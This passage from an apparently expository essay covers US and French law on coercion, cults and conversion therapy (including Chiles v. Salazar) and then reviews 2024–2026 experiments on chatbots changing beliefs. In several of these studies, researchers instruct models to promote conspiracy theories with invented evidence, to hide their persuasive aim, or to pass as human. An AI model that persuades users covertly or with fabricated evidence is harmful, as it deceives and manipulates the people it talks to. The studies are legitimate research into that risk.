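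The Supreme Court took a position close to this one, holding that servitude is involuntary only if the victim works because of actual or threatened physical restraint, physical injury or legal coercion. The government had wanted to include any speech or conduct that left the victim with no tolerable alternative. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, thought this would criminalise everyday behaviour. It could cover a parent who threatened to withdraw affection from an adult child for refusing to work in the family business, and perhaps a religious leader who inspired followers to work for nothing. She also thought people would have no fair warning of what was forbidden if the crime depended entirely on the victim's state of mind.

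The men's isolation and vulnerability were still relevant evidence because they could explain why a threat had worked. The justices sent the case back for possible retrial, since a jury could have convicted the family on the physical and legal coercion alone.

### The trafficking statute

In the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, Congress criticised *Kozminski* by name for leaving out nonviolent methods that could have the same effect as violent ones. The Act also created a separate crime of forced labour, which now carries up to 20 years in prison. A person commits it by knowingly obtaining someone's labour or services through force, serious harm, abuse of the legal process or threats of these, or through a scheme intended to make the victim believe that refusing would lead to serious harm.

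Since 2008 the statute has defined serious harm to include psychological, financial and reputational harm. The harm must be serious enough to make a reasonable person "of the same background and in the same circumstances" keep working to avoid it.

The definition meets some of O'Connor's concerns. A jury considers what the accused did and how a reasonable person in the victim's circumstances would have reacted. It does not have to find that the victim had lost their free will, which the judge in *Fishman* thought experts had no agreed way of establishing. But the victim's circumstances can include years of a group's teaching, and someone who has absorbed that teaching may fear things that would not worry an outsider.

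Marc and Claire Headley sued the Church of Scientology for forced labour after leaving its religious order, the Sea Organization. They said they had stayed partly because, if they left, they would lose contact with relatives and friends in the church and face a large bill for past training. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against them. The court considered these legitimate consequences that the church could warn them about, and noted that they had had many chances to leave. The exit costs that Benjamin Zablocki described therefore do not amount to forced labour on their own, even under the wider statute.

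### NXIVM and OneTaste

Keith Raniere ran NXIVM, a company near Albany, New York, that sold self-improvement courses. In 2015 he set up a secret society within the company, where women called "masters" recruited other women as "slaves". Recruiters presented it as a women's group and hid his role. To join, a woman had to hand over "collateral", such as nude photographs or letters making damaging accusations against her family, and she later had to supply more. Members did unpaid work for their masters, and some were ordered to have sex with Raniere. Several were branded with a symbol without knowing that it contained his initials.

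In June 2019 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Raniere of racketeering, sex trafficking, forced labour conspiracy and other crimes, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 years in prison. His lawyer had argued that the women were adults who had agreed to join, and that the collateral, which nobody had ever released, was a sign of commitment.

OneTaste, founded in San Francisco, taught "orgasmic meditation", a practice of partnered sexual touching. Prosecutors charged its founder, Nicole Daedone, and its former head of sales, Rachel Cherwitz, with conspiring to obtain forced labour. They said the two women had sought out people with past trauma, encouraged them to go into debt for courses, controlled where they lived and directed some of them to perform sexual acts with investors and customers. The defence replied that the alleged victims were adults who had chosen an unconventional life,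 could leave it and later regretted it, and that the government was reviving the idea of brainwashing under another name. A jury in the same Brooklyn court convicted both women in June 2025.

This objection is weak against the NXIVM verdict. Holding a person's nude photographs and expecting obedience is very like blackmail, and a jury can recognise that without any theory of mind control. The women's agreement to join also counts for less because the recruiters had concealed who was in charge, much as the lies at Boonville undermined consent in *Molko*.

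OneTaste is a harder case. Witnesses could describe debts, unpaid work and sexual instructions, but the alleged pressure was more diffuse than a file of compromising photographs, and some of it came from the teaching itself. Prosecutors also charged only conspiracy, so the jury had to find that the defendants had agreed to obtain labour by forbidden means, but not that any particular woman had been unable to refuse. The verdict is therefore poor evidence that indoctrination can remove someone's ability to choose.

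### France's offence of psychological subjection

French legislators first considered creating a crime of "mental manipulation", but dropped it after churches and human rights advocates objected. Instead, the About-Picard law of June 2001 extended an existing offence of abusing a person's weakness to cover people in a state of psychological subjection caused by serious or repeated pressure, or by "techniques likely to alter judgment". The abuser had to lead the victim into an act, or a failure to act, that seriously harmed the victim, which could include giving away their savings.

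A French law of 10 May 2024 made it a separate offence to put or keep someone in a state of psychological or physical subjection. Prosecutors must still show that the subjection seriously damaged the person's physical or mental health or led them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. But they no longer have to prove that the accused exploited it to bring about a particular harmful act. The basic penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

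An American prosecutor has to connect the pressure to labour, services or sex. The French offence can apply even when the leader gains nothing, so it protects people the American statute does not cover, such as a member who becomes ill after months of fasting and isolation. But it also requires courts to decide which techniques alter judgment and when persuasion becomes subjection. The requirement of serious harm limits the offence but does not settle those questions, because people can also be badly harmed by beliefs they reached freely.

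The same 2024 law punishes people who use repeated pressure to persuade a patient to stop medical treatment when stopping is likely to have very serious consequences. There is no offence if the circumstances show that the patient's decision was free and informed.

### *Chiles v. Salazar*

Conversion therapy is an attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. A 2022 French law punishes such attempts, including those made through repeated remarks, if they damage the person's health. Twenty-seven US states ban conversion therapy fully or partly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026).

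Colorado's 2019 law forbids licensed counsellors to practise conversion therapy on minors. This covers any attempt to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity, including attempts to change their behaviour or reduce their attraction to people of the same sex. Counsellors may offer "acceptance, support, and understanding" as a client explores their identity, and may assist someone undergoing gender transition. Anyone in Colorado can complain to a regulatory board, which can fine counsellors, put them on probation or take away their licence.

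Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged the law as it applied to her. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) takes its description of her methods from her own complaint. She said she begins without predetermined goals and asks clients, including minors, what they want. Some are content with their sexuality and want help with family or social problems. Others want to reduce unwanted attractions or feel more at ease with their bodies, and she tries to help them. She uses no drugs, physical techniques or coercion.

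The lower courts had held that the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so Colorado had to show only that the law was rationally related to a legitimate aim. On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court held, 8–1, that this test was too lenient. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles does nothing but talk, and that calling her speech a "treatment" did not turn it into conduct.

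The majority found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, the kind of speech restriction that American courts distrust most, because it allowed counsellors to support only one side of a disputed question. Under the law, a counsellor may help a gay teenager accept his orientation but may not help him try to change it, even if he asks.

Such a law has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. States rarely succeed. Colorado argued for a more lenient standard because states have always licensed doctors, required informed consent and allowed malpractice suits. Gorsuch replied that licensing traditionally concerned a person's qualifications, and that informed-consent rules usually concern a physical procedure and require doctors to disclose facts. He added that malpractice suits require proof that the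 professional injured the patient.

He also pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Colorado's argument, a state could at that time have punished counsellors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

The Court left the ban on physical methods alone and did not strike the law down. It sent Chiles's case back to a lower court to decide whether the law can meet the stricter standard, Whitehurst (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rules against Colo. ban on conversion therapy for LGBT kids*.

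### Kagan and Jackson on neutral rules

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about laws that restrict what therapists discuss but don't favor one side. She thought such a law would raise "a different and more difficult question", because it might pose little danger that the government was suppressing ideas it disliked. She added that a law banning therapy that affirms a minor's identity would be unconstitutional for the same reason as Colorado's.

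Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the sole dissenter, argued that Colorado had banned a treatment that happened to consist of words (opinion reprinted in edited form in Barnett and Blackman, 2026, *Chiles v. Salazar*). Chiles could still criticise the law, publish papers in favour of conversion therapy and tell clients what she thought of it, but she could not practise it on children. Jackson reasoned that patients go to a professional because they cannot judge the medical literature themselves, so the state may insist on "competence, not debate".

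Jackson also doubted that a standard of care could be neutral. A state can surely forbid a dietitian from telling an anorexic patient to eat less, or a doctor from encouraging a patient's suicide, and each rule bans one message while allowing its opposite. The majority has no easy answer to these examples. It can point to malpractice law, but patients normally sue after they have been hurt, and licensing boards exist partly to act before that.

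Her safeguard is not fully convincing either. She would treat a law that departed sharply from medical opinion as possible evidence that the state was targeting ideas, but this would not have protected gay patients when medical opinion was itself the problem. She replied to Gorsuch that legislatures can change the law when the evidence changes. That may take decades, however, and counsellors forbidden to try the alternative cannot help produce the evidence.

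### The evidence on conversion therapy

The majority did not decide whether conversion therapy is harmful. Colorado said it had acted on growing evidence linking the practice to depression, anxiety and suicide attempts, and Jackson cited former patients who described lasting shame and self-hatred.

There is little evidence that therapy to change sexual orientation works. In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies published since 1960. The more rigorous studies were mostly old tests of aversive methods such as electric shocks. Lasting change was uncommon in these studies, and some participants were harmed. The task force found no study of recent, non-aversive methods rigorous enough to show whether they worked.

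The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer had seemed to offer contrary evidence in 2003. He interviewed 200 people who said their sexual orientation had changed. Many came to him through organisations that promoted such change, and people who have worked hard to change have reasons to report success. In 2012 he apologised, writing that he had no way to tell whether their accounts were credible.

Evidence of harm from conversion efforts comes mainly from large surveys. In one of more than 25,000 LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24, published in 2020, those who had undergone such efforts were more than twice as likely as the others to report having attempted suicide in the previous year. A survey of about 27,700 transgender adults, published the same year, found a similar association with lifetime suicide attempts.

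These surveys cannot show how much of the difference the therapy caused. Parents who send a child to conversion therapy may also reject the child in other ways, and distressed teenagers may be more likely to end up in any kind of therapy. In 2022 the sociologist Paul Sullins reanalysed a survey of 1,518 gay, lesbian and bisexual adults and argued that much of the suicidal behaviour had come before the therapy. The original researchers rejected his analysis. About four-fifths of the people in that survey who had undergone conversion efforts had done so with a religious leader, whom a law about licensed counsellors would not cover. None of these studies looks separately at talk therapy with a client who has chosen the goal, which is what Chiles says she provides.

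This evidence is a good reason for parents and professional bodies to avoid conversion therapy, since its benefits are unproven and people who have been through it tend to be worse off. But a state facing strict scrutiny needs stronger evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed correlation but not causation. Colorado's surveys have the same weakness, though the state also has patients' testimony about the treatment.

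### Malpractice after *Chiles*

The ruling seems to leave malpractice suits available. Gorsuch compared them favourably with Colorado's law because patients must prove an injury and can sometimes consent to unorthodox care. Talk therapy has led to large claims before. The New Republic's *Hooray for Brown Jackson’s Brave Dissent in the Colorado Trans Case* recalls therapists who convinced children that their parents or others had abused them, and malpractice verdicts in the millions. In one such dispute, Patricia Burgus and her family received $10.6 million in a 1997 settlement after psychiatric treatment in Chicago, which included hypnosis and drugs, led her to believe that she had taken part in satanic murders.

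Colorado's legislature responded within weeks by revising its conversion therapy ban, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 1 June. NCLR's *Colorado Immediately Integrates U.S. Supreme Court Guidance to Preserve Ban* (2026), a press release from supporters of the change, describes the revised ban as viewpoint-neutral. The law restricts therapists from imposing a predetermined outcome on a client. It also lets former patients sue for damages and removes a two-year time limit on their claims, according to The Washington Times (2026). In its estimate of the law's costs, the Colorado General Assembly (2026) raised the possibility that the state itself could face some of these suits if its prisons or mental hospitals ever used conversion therapy.

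The new wording could permit what Chiles does, since she says she starts with no predetermined goals. A counsellor who pushed a reluctant teenager in either direction would face more legal risk. This is closer to a rule about method than about opinion, and the distinction it draws resembles the one between exit counselling and deprogramming. The right to sue is more open to challenge if it covers only attempts to change a person's orientation or identity, because the state would again be singling out one side.

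Michigan agreed not to enforce its ban on conversion therapy, as WMUK's *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban* (2026) reported at the end of July. A federal judge in Washington State has partly revived a family therapist's challenge to the ban there, according to Law360's *Case Challenging Ban On 'Conversion Therapy' Reopened*.

### Consent by minors and parents

In the opinion, Gorsuch wrote of Chiles's "consenting clients" but did not examine who consents for the minors the law protected. Colorado lets young people consent to psychotherapy from the age of twelve, and a parent normally decides for younger children. Parental consent had also distinguished the deprogramming of Jason Scott's younger brothers from his own.

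A fourteen-year-old who tells a counsellor that he wants to stop being attracted to boys may mean it. He may also have learned that his parents will be angry or heartbroken if he says anything else, and they may be paying for the session and waiting outside. Chiles's practice of asking clients for their goals protects them from an overbearing therapist but does little to protect them from an overbearing family. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that the Court never considered the child as someone with their own rights and interests. A counsellor could partly address the family's influence by seeing the young person alone and finding out how the goal arose before working towards it.

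### Speech produced by software

Colorado's original 2019 law applied only to people with a licence. The state conceded at the hearing that "life coaches" and others without one could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. The law also would not have stopped a chatbot, which has no licence, from telling a teenager how to suppress his attractions.

It is unclear whether a state that restricted chatbots would have to meet the same test. Much of the majority's reasoning is about a person's right to decide what to say, and a program has no such right. The company that built it might claim one, especially if it had chosen the views the program expresses. Users could argue that they have a right to receive the answers, regardless of the source. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output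 was speech.

Much would also depend on how the state wrote the rule. A rule that let chatbots affirm a user's identity but not question it would resemble Colorado's old law. Some states have instead restricted AI therapy regardless of what the program advises, which would raise the question Kagan left open.

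## AI conversations that change factual beliefs, 2024–2026

Since 2024, researchers have shown in experiments that chatbots can change what people believe, which makes it more important whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Most of these experiments use a debunking dialogue, in which researchers instruct an AI model to argue a person out of a specific false belief.

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign participants to the dialogue or to something else, so a later difference between the groups is good evidence that the dialogue caused it. The research on deprogramming lacked this advantage because worried families decided who was deprogrammed.

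### How a debunking dialogue works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) introduced the method in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the description, evidence and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the participant that the theory was wrong. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, the participant rated the same sentence again. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

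The researchers thought earlier debunking attempts had failed because they were too general. Two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence, and a committed believer often knows more about the subject than a friend who tries to argue with them. A model can address the particular document or coincidence that a believer finds convincing.

In the first experiment, with 774 believers, belief fell 16.8 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the control conversation. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. About 27 per cent of the first experiment's debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that belief had risen again.

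These figures come from the original article. In September 2026 the researchers corrected the study's public data. The main analyses in the revised archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from* (2024), include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The archive still reports a drop in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-ULTRA, the CIA programme that funded Ewen Cameron. Their belief did not fall, which is reassuring, but they were too few to show much.

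The dialogue worked less well on people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world, lowering their belief by about 6 points. The participants were also Americans paid to answer online surveys, and the researchers acknowledged that people active in conspiracy groups might respond differently. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) studied the transcripts for *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* and found that the participants most invested in a theory often resisted. One told the model, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and her co-authors warn that a dialogue could strengthen the beliefs of people who resist it, and that an average drop would conceal this.

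### The facts and the messenger

A short AI chat might change minds because of the evidence it gives, because people defer to a machine, or because the machine is polite. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) tested eight versions of the dialogue on 1,297 people. The effect survived when they told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, and when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when they told the model to persuade without giving counterevidence.

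The method still worked when participants knew its purpose. This suggests that it did not depend on hiding that purpose, which is useful evidence on whether it is manipulation.

How much the messenger matters is less clear. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, though the same model wrote the messages in both cases. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other claims that most experts reject fell by about 5, with no detectable difference between the two labels.

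In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied people who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The second group also saw their partner as more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the remaining participants may have been unusually trusting.

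The two studies covered different topics at different times, so both results could be right. People may also have grown warier of AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* likewise suggests that a model is less persuasive if people think it is politically biased. If Ballot and colleagues are right about health, disclosing that the persuader is an AI reduces its effect by about 6 points, so anyone who cares only about results has a reason to lie about it.

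### Theories about events that are still unfolding

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments, each run within days of a shooting. So soon after the event, there was no body of debunking work to draw on like the one built up over decades against the claim that the moon landing was a hoax. The first experiment followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial views about it. The second followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042.

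Both events happened after the models' training ended, so the researchers wrote the confirmed facts, the claims already disproved, and the open questions into the model's instructions. One group of participants had the debunking dialogue, a second read a sheet of fifteen facts with sources, and a third debated cats and dogs with the model.

| Drop in belief after the dialogue, in points | Trump | Kirk |
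|---|---|---|
| Compared with the unrelated conversation | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Compared with the fact sheet | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The fact sheet alone therefore had little effect, about one point more than a chat about pets. Tailoring may not explain the dialogue's advantage, since a conversation also holds people's attention and the model was trying to persuade them. The advantage was less consistent on other questions. When the researchers asked directly whether there had been a cover-up of the Trump shooting, the dialogue outperformed the fact sheet by only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

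Believers started at about 64 on average across the study's scales, so a 7-point drop leaves a typical believer at 57, a little less sure but still on the believing side of the scale. The average may combine a few people who changed their minds completely with many who hardly moved. Still, nobody knew the Trump gunman's motive at the time, so a little more doubt may have been all the evidence could justify.

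The model's approach varied with how much investigators knew. After the Trump shooting, it relied less on facts than it did in dialogues about older theories, and spent more of its sentences urging caution, asking questions and recommending reliable sources. Investigators knew more about Kirk's killer, and in those dialogues the model argued much as it did about older theories, with more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories cause. The researchers did not vary these strategies, so they cannot tell which ones worked. In 34 cases, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

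Neither experiment followed up on belief in the original theory, so it is unknown whether the 7-point effect lasted. Instead, the researchers asked about new events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities charged another man with trying to kill him. Among the 270 believers who answered a new survey, those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue were much less likely to think the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden from most people.

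The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was a better test, with 872 believers and an analysis registered in advance. It found no effect on theories about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the dialogue group, but after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. It is therefore doubtful that one debunking dialogue makes people more sceptical of the next theory.

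### Antisemitic theories and election denial

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, tested whether evidence can weaken beliefs that prejudice and party loyalty might protect. The participants were 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Discussing the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by 9.3 points compared with only reading a statement that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

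In the dialogue group, average belief fell from 82 to 67, and was 70 among those who answered again about a month later. Belief in the control group also declined over that month, so the dialogue explains only part of the later drop from 82. Participants who held the most antisemitic theories changed least.

The dialogue did not improve attitudes towards Jews overall, but among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than those of the control group. The Anti-Defamation League, which supported the study, announced a 25 per cent improvement in its press release *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025). That figure comes from this group.

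The effects on election denial were much smaller. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments for *Dialogues on Democracy* with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 result. A dialogue that answered participants' own reasons reduced their belief in outcome-changing fraud by 2 to 3 points, and their confidence in the specific claims they had made by about the same amount (*Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*).

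In the second experiment, a model instructed not to use facts told people they were wrong. This lowered belief in a stolen election by 3.3 points, at least as much as the factual dialogue did. Only the factual dialogue reduced participants' confidence in their own claims. Perhaps people will concede a point of evidence but keep their conclusion, or lower a general rating because someone has contradicted them.

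In another version of the dialogue, the model fitted its argument to values that participants had described earlier. The researchers told it not to make it obvious that it knew them. This hidden tailoring worked no better than an ordinary debunking dialogue, and it is closer to manipulation.

### When the model argues for the conspiracy

In all these studies, the researchers had the model argue for the side they thought was true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested the other side. Its 3,996 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. Only people who rated their belief in the theory between 25 and 75 could take part, and the average in the first experiment was 55. This made the comparison fair because belief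 had about as much room to rise as to fall, but the results do not show whether a model could convert a firm sceptic.

Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o in three of the four experiments. In the fourth, they used four of the most advanced models of the time. They allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

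| Model | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when refuting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the model promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief about as much as the model refuting it lowered belief. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, and the model followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory 97 per cent of the time. Participants in these experiments said the promoting model gave them more new information and stronger arguments, and they rated the two models as about equally unbiased. However, the refuting model did better on a combined score across all four experiments. The paper does not explain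 this discrepancy, so the ratings are less reliable than the changes in belief.

On some measures, the model was more effective at refuting theories than at promoting them. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model refuted a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it promoted one. In the fourth, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Refutation cut the share who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by about 9 points at most, a change that could be due to chance. People seem more cautious about supporting a theory in public than about privately suspecting it is true.

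The third experiment tested a simple safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It reduced the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left refutation about as strong as before. One reason is that in 15 per cent of the promoting conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by about 14 points in those conversations. But promotion was also weaker when the model did argue for the theory.

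The instruction did not stop the model from misleading people, because carefully chosen true facts can leave a false impression when the context is omitted. Checking each claim separately would miss much of this. In each of the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a belief still raised that belief by about 11 points.

Without any such instruction, GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually argued against the theory the researchers told it to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that resists this use, although the other three models did not.

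Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a corrective conversation. They were told that the AI might have lied to them, and a new instance of GPT-4o, given the full transcript, rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the promoting conversation. One participant who was unsure whether the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour went from 49 to 99 after the promoting conversation and to 10 after the correction.

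A person misled by a chatbot outside an experiment is unlikely to get this help. Here, the researchers knew about the deception, had a record of it, and corrected it within minutes. The swing from 49 to 99 to 10 is also a little worrying, because the participant twice came close to certainty based on their most recent conversation with a model.

### Comparison with deprogramming

The participants in these experiments were adults who had signed up for a paid study, and they were free to close the browser and leave. Jason Scott, by contrast, had to pretend that his deprogrammer had convinced him before he could get away. In the promotion experiments, a button that ended the conversation appeared after the participant's second message. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking group, compared with 3 from the group that talked about pets.

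The record on disclosure is more mixed. Most participants knew they were talking to an AI, but Boissin and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues deliberately misled some of theirs. Participants who know they are talking to an AI may still not know that it has been instructed to change their minds. Someone who agrees to chat with an AI in a survey is in a similar position to a member of a religious group who has agreed only to talk with an exit counsellor. *Just the facts* suggests that announcing the aim makes the dialogues only slightly less effective, so developers who run them have no good excuse for not disclosing it.

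The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because studies of deprogramming counted people who left a group, while the AI studies measure confidence in a statement. About 60 per cent of deprogrammed people left after days of argument, though some would have left anyway. In the 2024 study, about a quarter of the debunking group became sceptical after eight minutes. Although that looks impressive for the time spent, a person who gives up a theory about the Kennedy assassination rarely loses as much as someone who leaves a close religious community. None of these experiments tried to change a belief on which a person's whole life depended.

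The changes in the 2024 study also lasted longer than many in the Chinese prisons. Costello and colleagues took the two-month persistence as a sign that participants had thought seriously about the arguments. They may be right, but serious thought does not guarantee a true conclusion. The researchers who promoted conspiracy theories could not ethically leave people deceived for two months, so nobody knows whether the false beliefs would have lasted as long.

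Deprogrammers used a convert's change of mind as evidence that they had been right about the group. The promotion experiments show that this reasoning fails even without force. People who were free to leave listened to what looked like evidence, found the arguments strong and moved towards theories that were mostly false. Since the same method can move people towards a theory or away from it, a change of mind doesn't show that the new belief is correct, however highly people think of the conversation afterwards.

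Finding out whether the persuader was right requires independently checking its claims and what it left out. It also helps to know whether the model would have argued the other way if the facts had been different. A fact-checker who examined a sample of claims from the 2024 dialogues found them very accurate. But the model was instructed to argue against whatever theory the participant named, so the side it took was no evidence that the theory was false.

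## AI influence on moral and political views, 2025–2026

A fact-checker can find out whether a document is forged, but not how wrong it is for a manager to promote an incompetent relative or whether the state should guarantee everyone an income. Facts bear on both questions, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree on the answers. The judges in *Katz* saw a similar difficulty with religion. Researchers can defend a debunking dialogue by showing that the belief was false. Someone who shifts another person's values usually can't defend it that way, so the justification depends more on how they did it and whether the person consented.

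### Moral judgments in Hong Kong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant rated eight mildly bad acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the eight rounds the chatbot discussed the act, and in the other four it discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

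The chatbot's hidden instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" but told it to influence the participant's rating subtly and never reveal which way it was pushing. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it brought up harm and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.

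| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, and these ratings changed much less consistently. Teng and colleagues write that the effect on moral judgments grew over the two weeks, but the increase after the conversation was small enough to be due to chance.

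A larger problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to be followed by less extreme ones anyway, because a passing mood or a hasty reading helped produce them. This effect, called regression to the mean, would hardly show in the bottom row of the table, which averages high and low ratings together, so the falls cancel the rises.

The study's supplement partly addresses this by splitting the ratings from the unrelated chats into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did, so regression to the mean probably does not explain the immediate shift. But two weeks later, the high ratings from the unrelated chats had also fallen significantly. Teng and colleagues reply that the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed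 level during those two weeks. That comparison starts after the conversation, when the unrelated ratings were still high and had more room to fall. To show a lasting effect, they would have to compare the total change since the first rating with the change in unrelated ratings that began equally high, and they do not report this. The evidence is therefore reasonable for an immediate effect but weak for a lasting one.

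Even the immediate shift may not be due to the chatbot's hidden aim. People who judged an act in seconds may moderate their view after thinking about it for five minutes, and the comparison conversations could not rule this out because they were about pets. A chatbot that discussed the same acts without trying to change the rating would have been a better comparison.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them. Asking participants whether the chatbot was trying to change their minds would test this directly.

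### Chatbots with a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used a stronger design that randomly assigned the direction of the argument. They built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from consequences (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

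The researchers scored the two ways of thinking separately. In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act brings about a greater good, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten the harm achieves too little, and both theories reject it. If *c* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree, and *i* the share they reject when the theories conflict, the scores are:

- utilitarian score *U* = *c* − *i*
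- deontological score *D* = *i* / (1 − *U*)

A person can score high on both measures. For example, someone who rejects 90 per cent of the harmful acts in the first case and 40 per cent in the second has a utilitarian score of 0.5 and a deontological score of 0.8.

Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other score roughly where it was. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by a large margin, 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay, although the deontological gap had shrunk by about two-fifths. Regression to the mean would have affected both groups alike, so this study is much better evidence than the Hong Kong study that a chatbot can shift moral judgments for at least two weeks.

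It is less clear what lasted, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and some may have remembered the verdict they had reached with the chatbot without adopting its theory. In a second experiment, the researchers looked for wider effects by asking 274 Americans about 11 new policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and compulsory military service. The rule-based chatbot raised deontological scores, and people with higher deontological scores were less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies. The researchers infer that the chatbot made people more resistant to new policies. However, they randomly assigned only which chatbot people talked to. Religion may lead some people both to hold strict moral rules and to oppose abortion, so scores and votes could be linked even if changing people's moral reasoning did not affect their votes. The utilitarian chatbot had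 no comparable effect on policy views.

Lyu and colleagues worry about "moral engineering" by developers who only want their systems to behave ethically. A chatbot that discusses moral dilemmas has to reason about them somehow, and a developer who avoids choosing a moral theory may still end up with a model that favours one. Telling users which principles the model follows would at least let them discount its advice.

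### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

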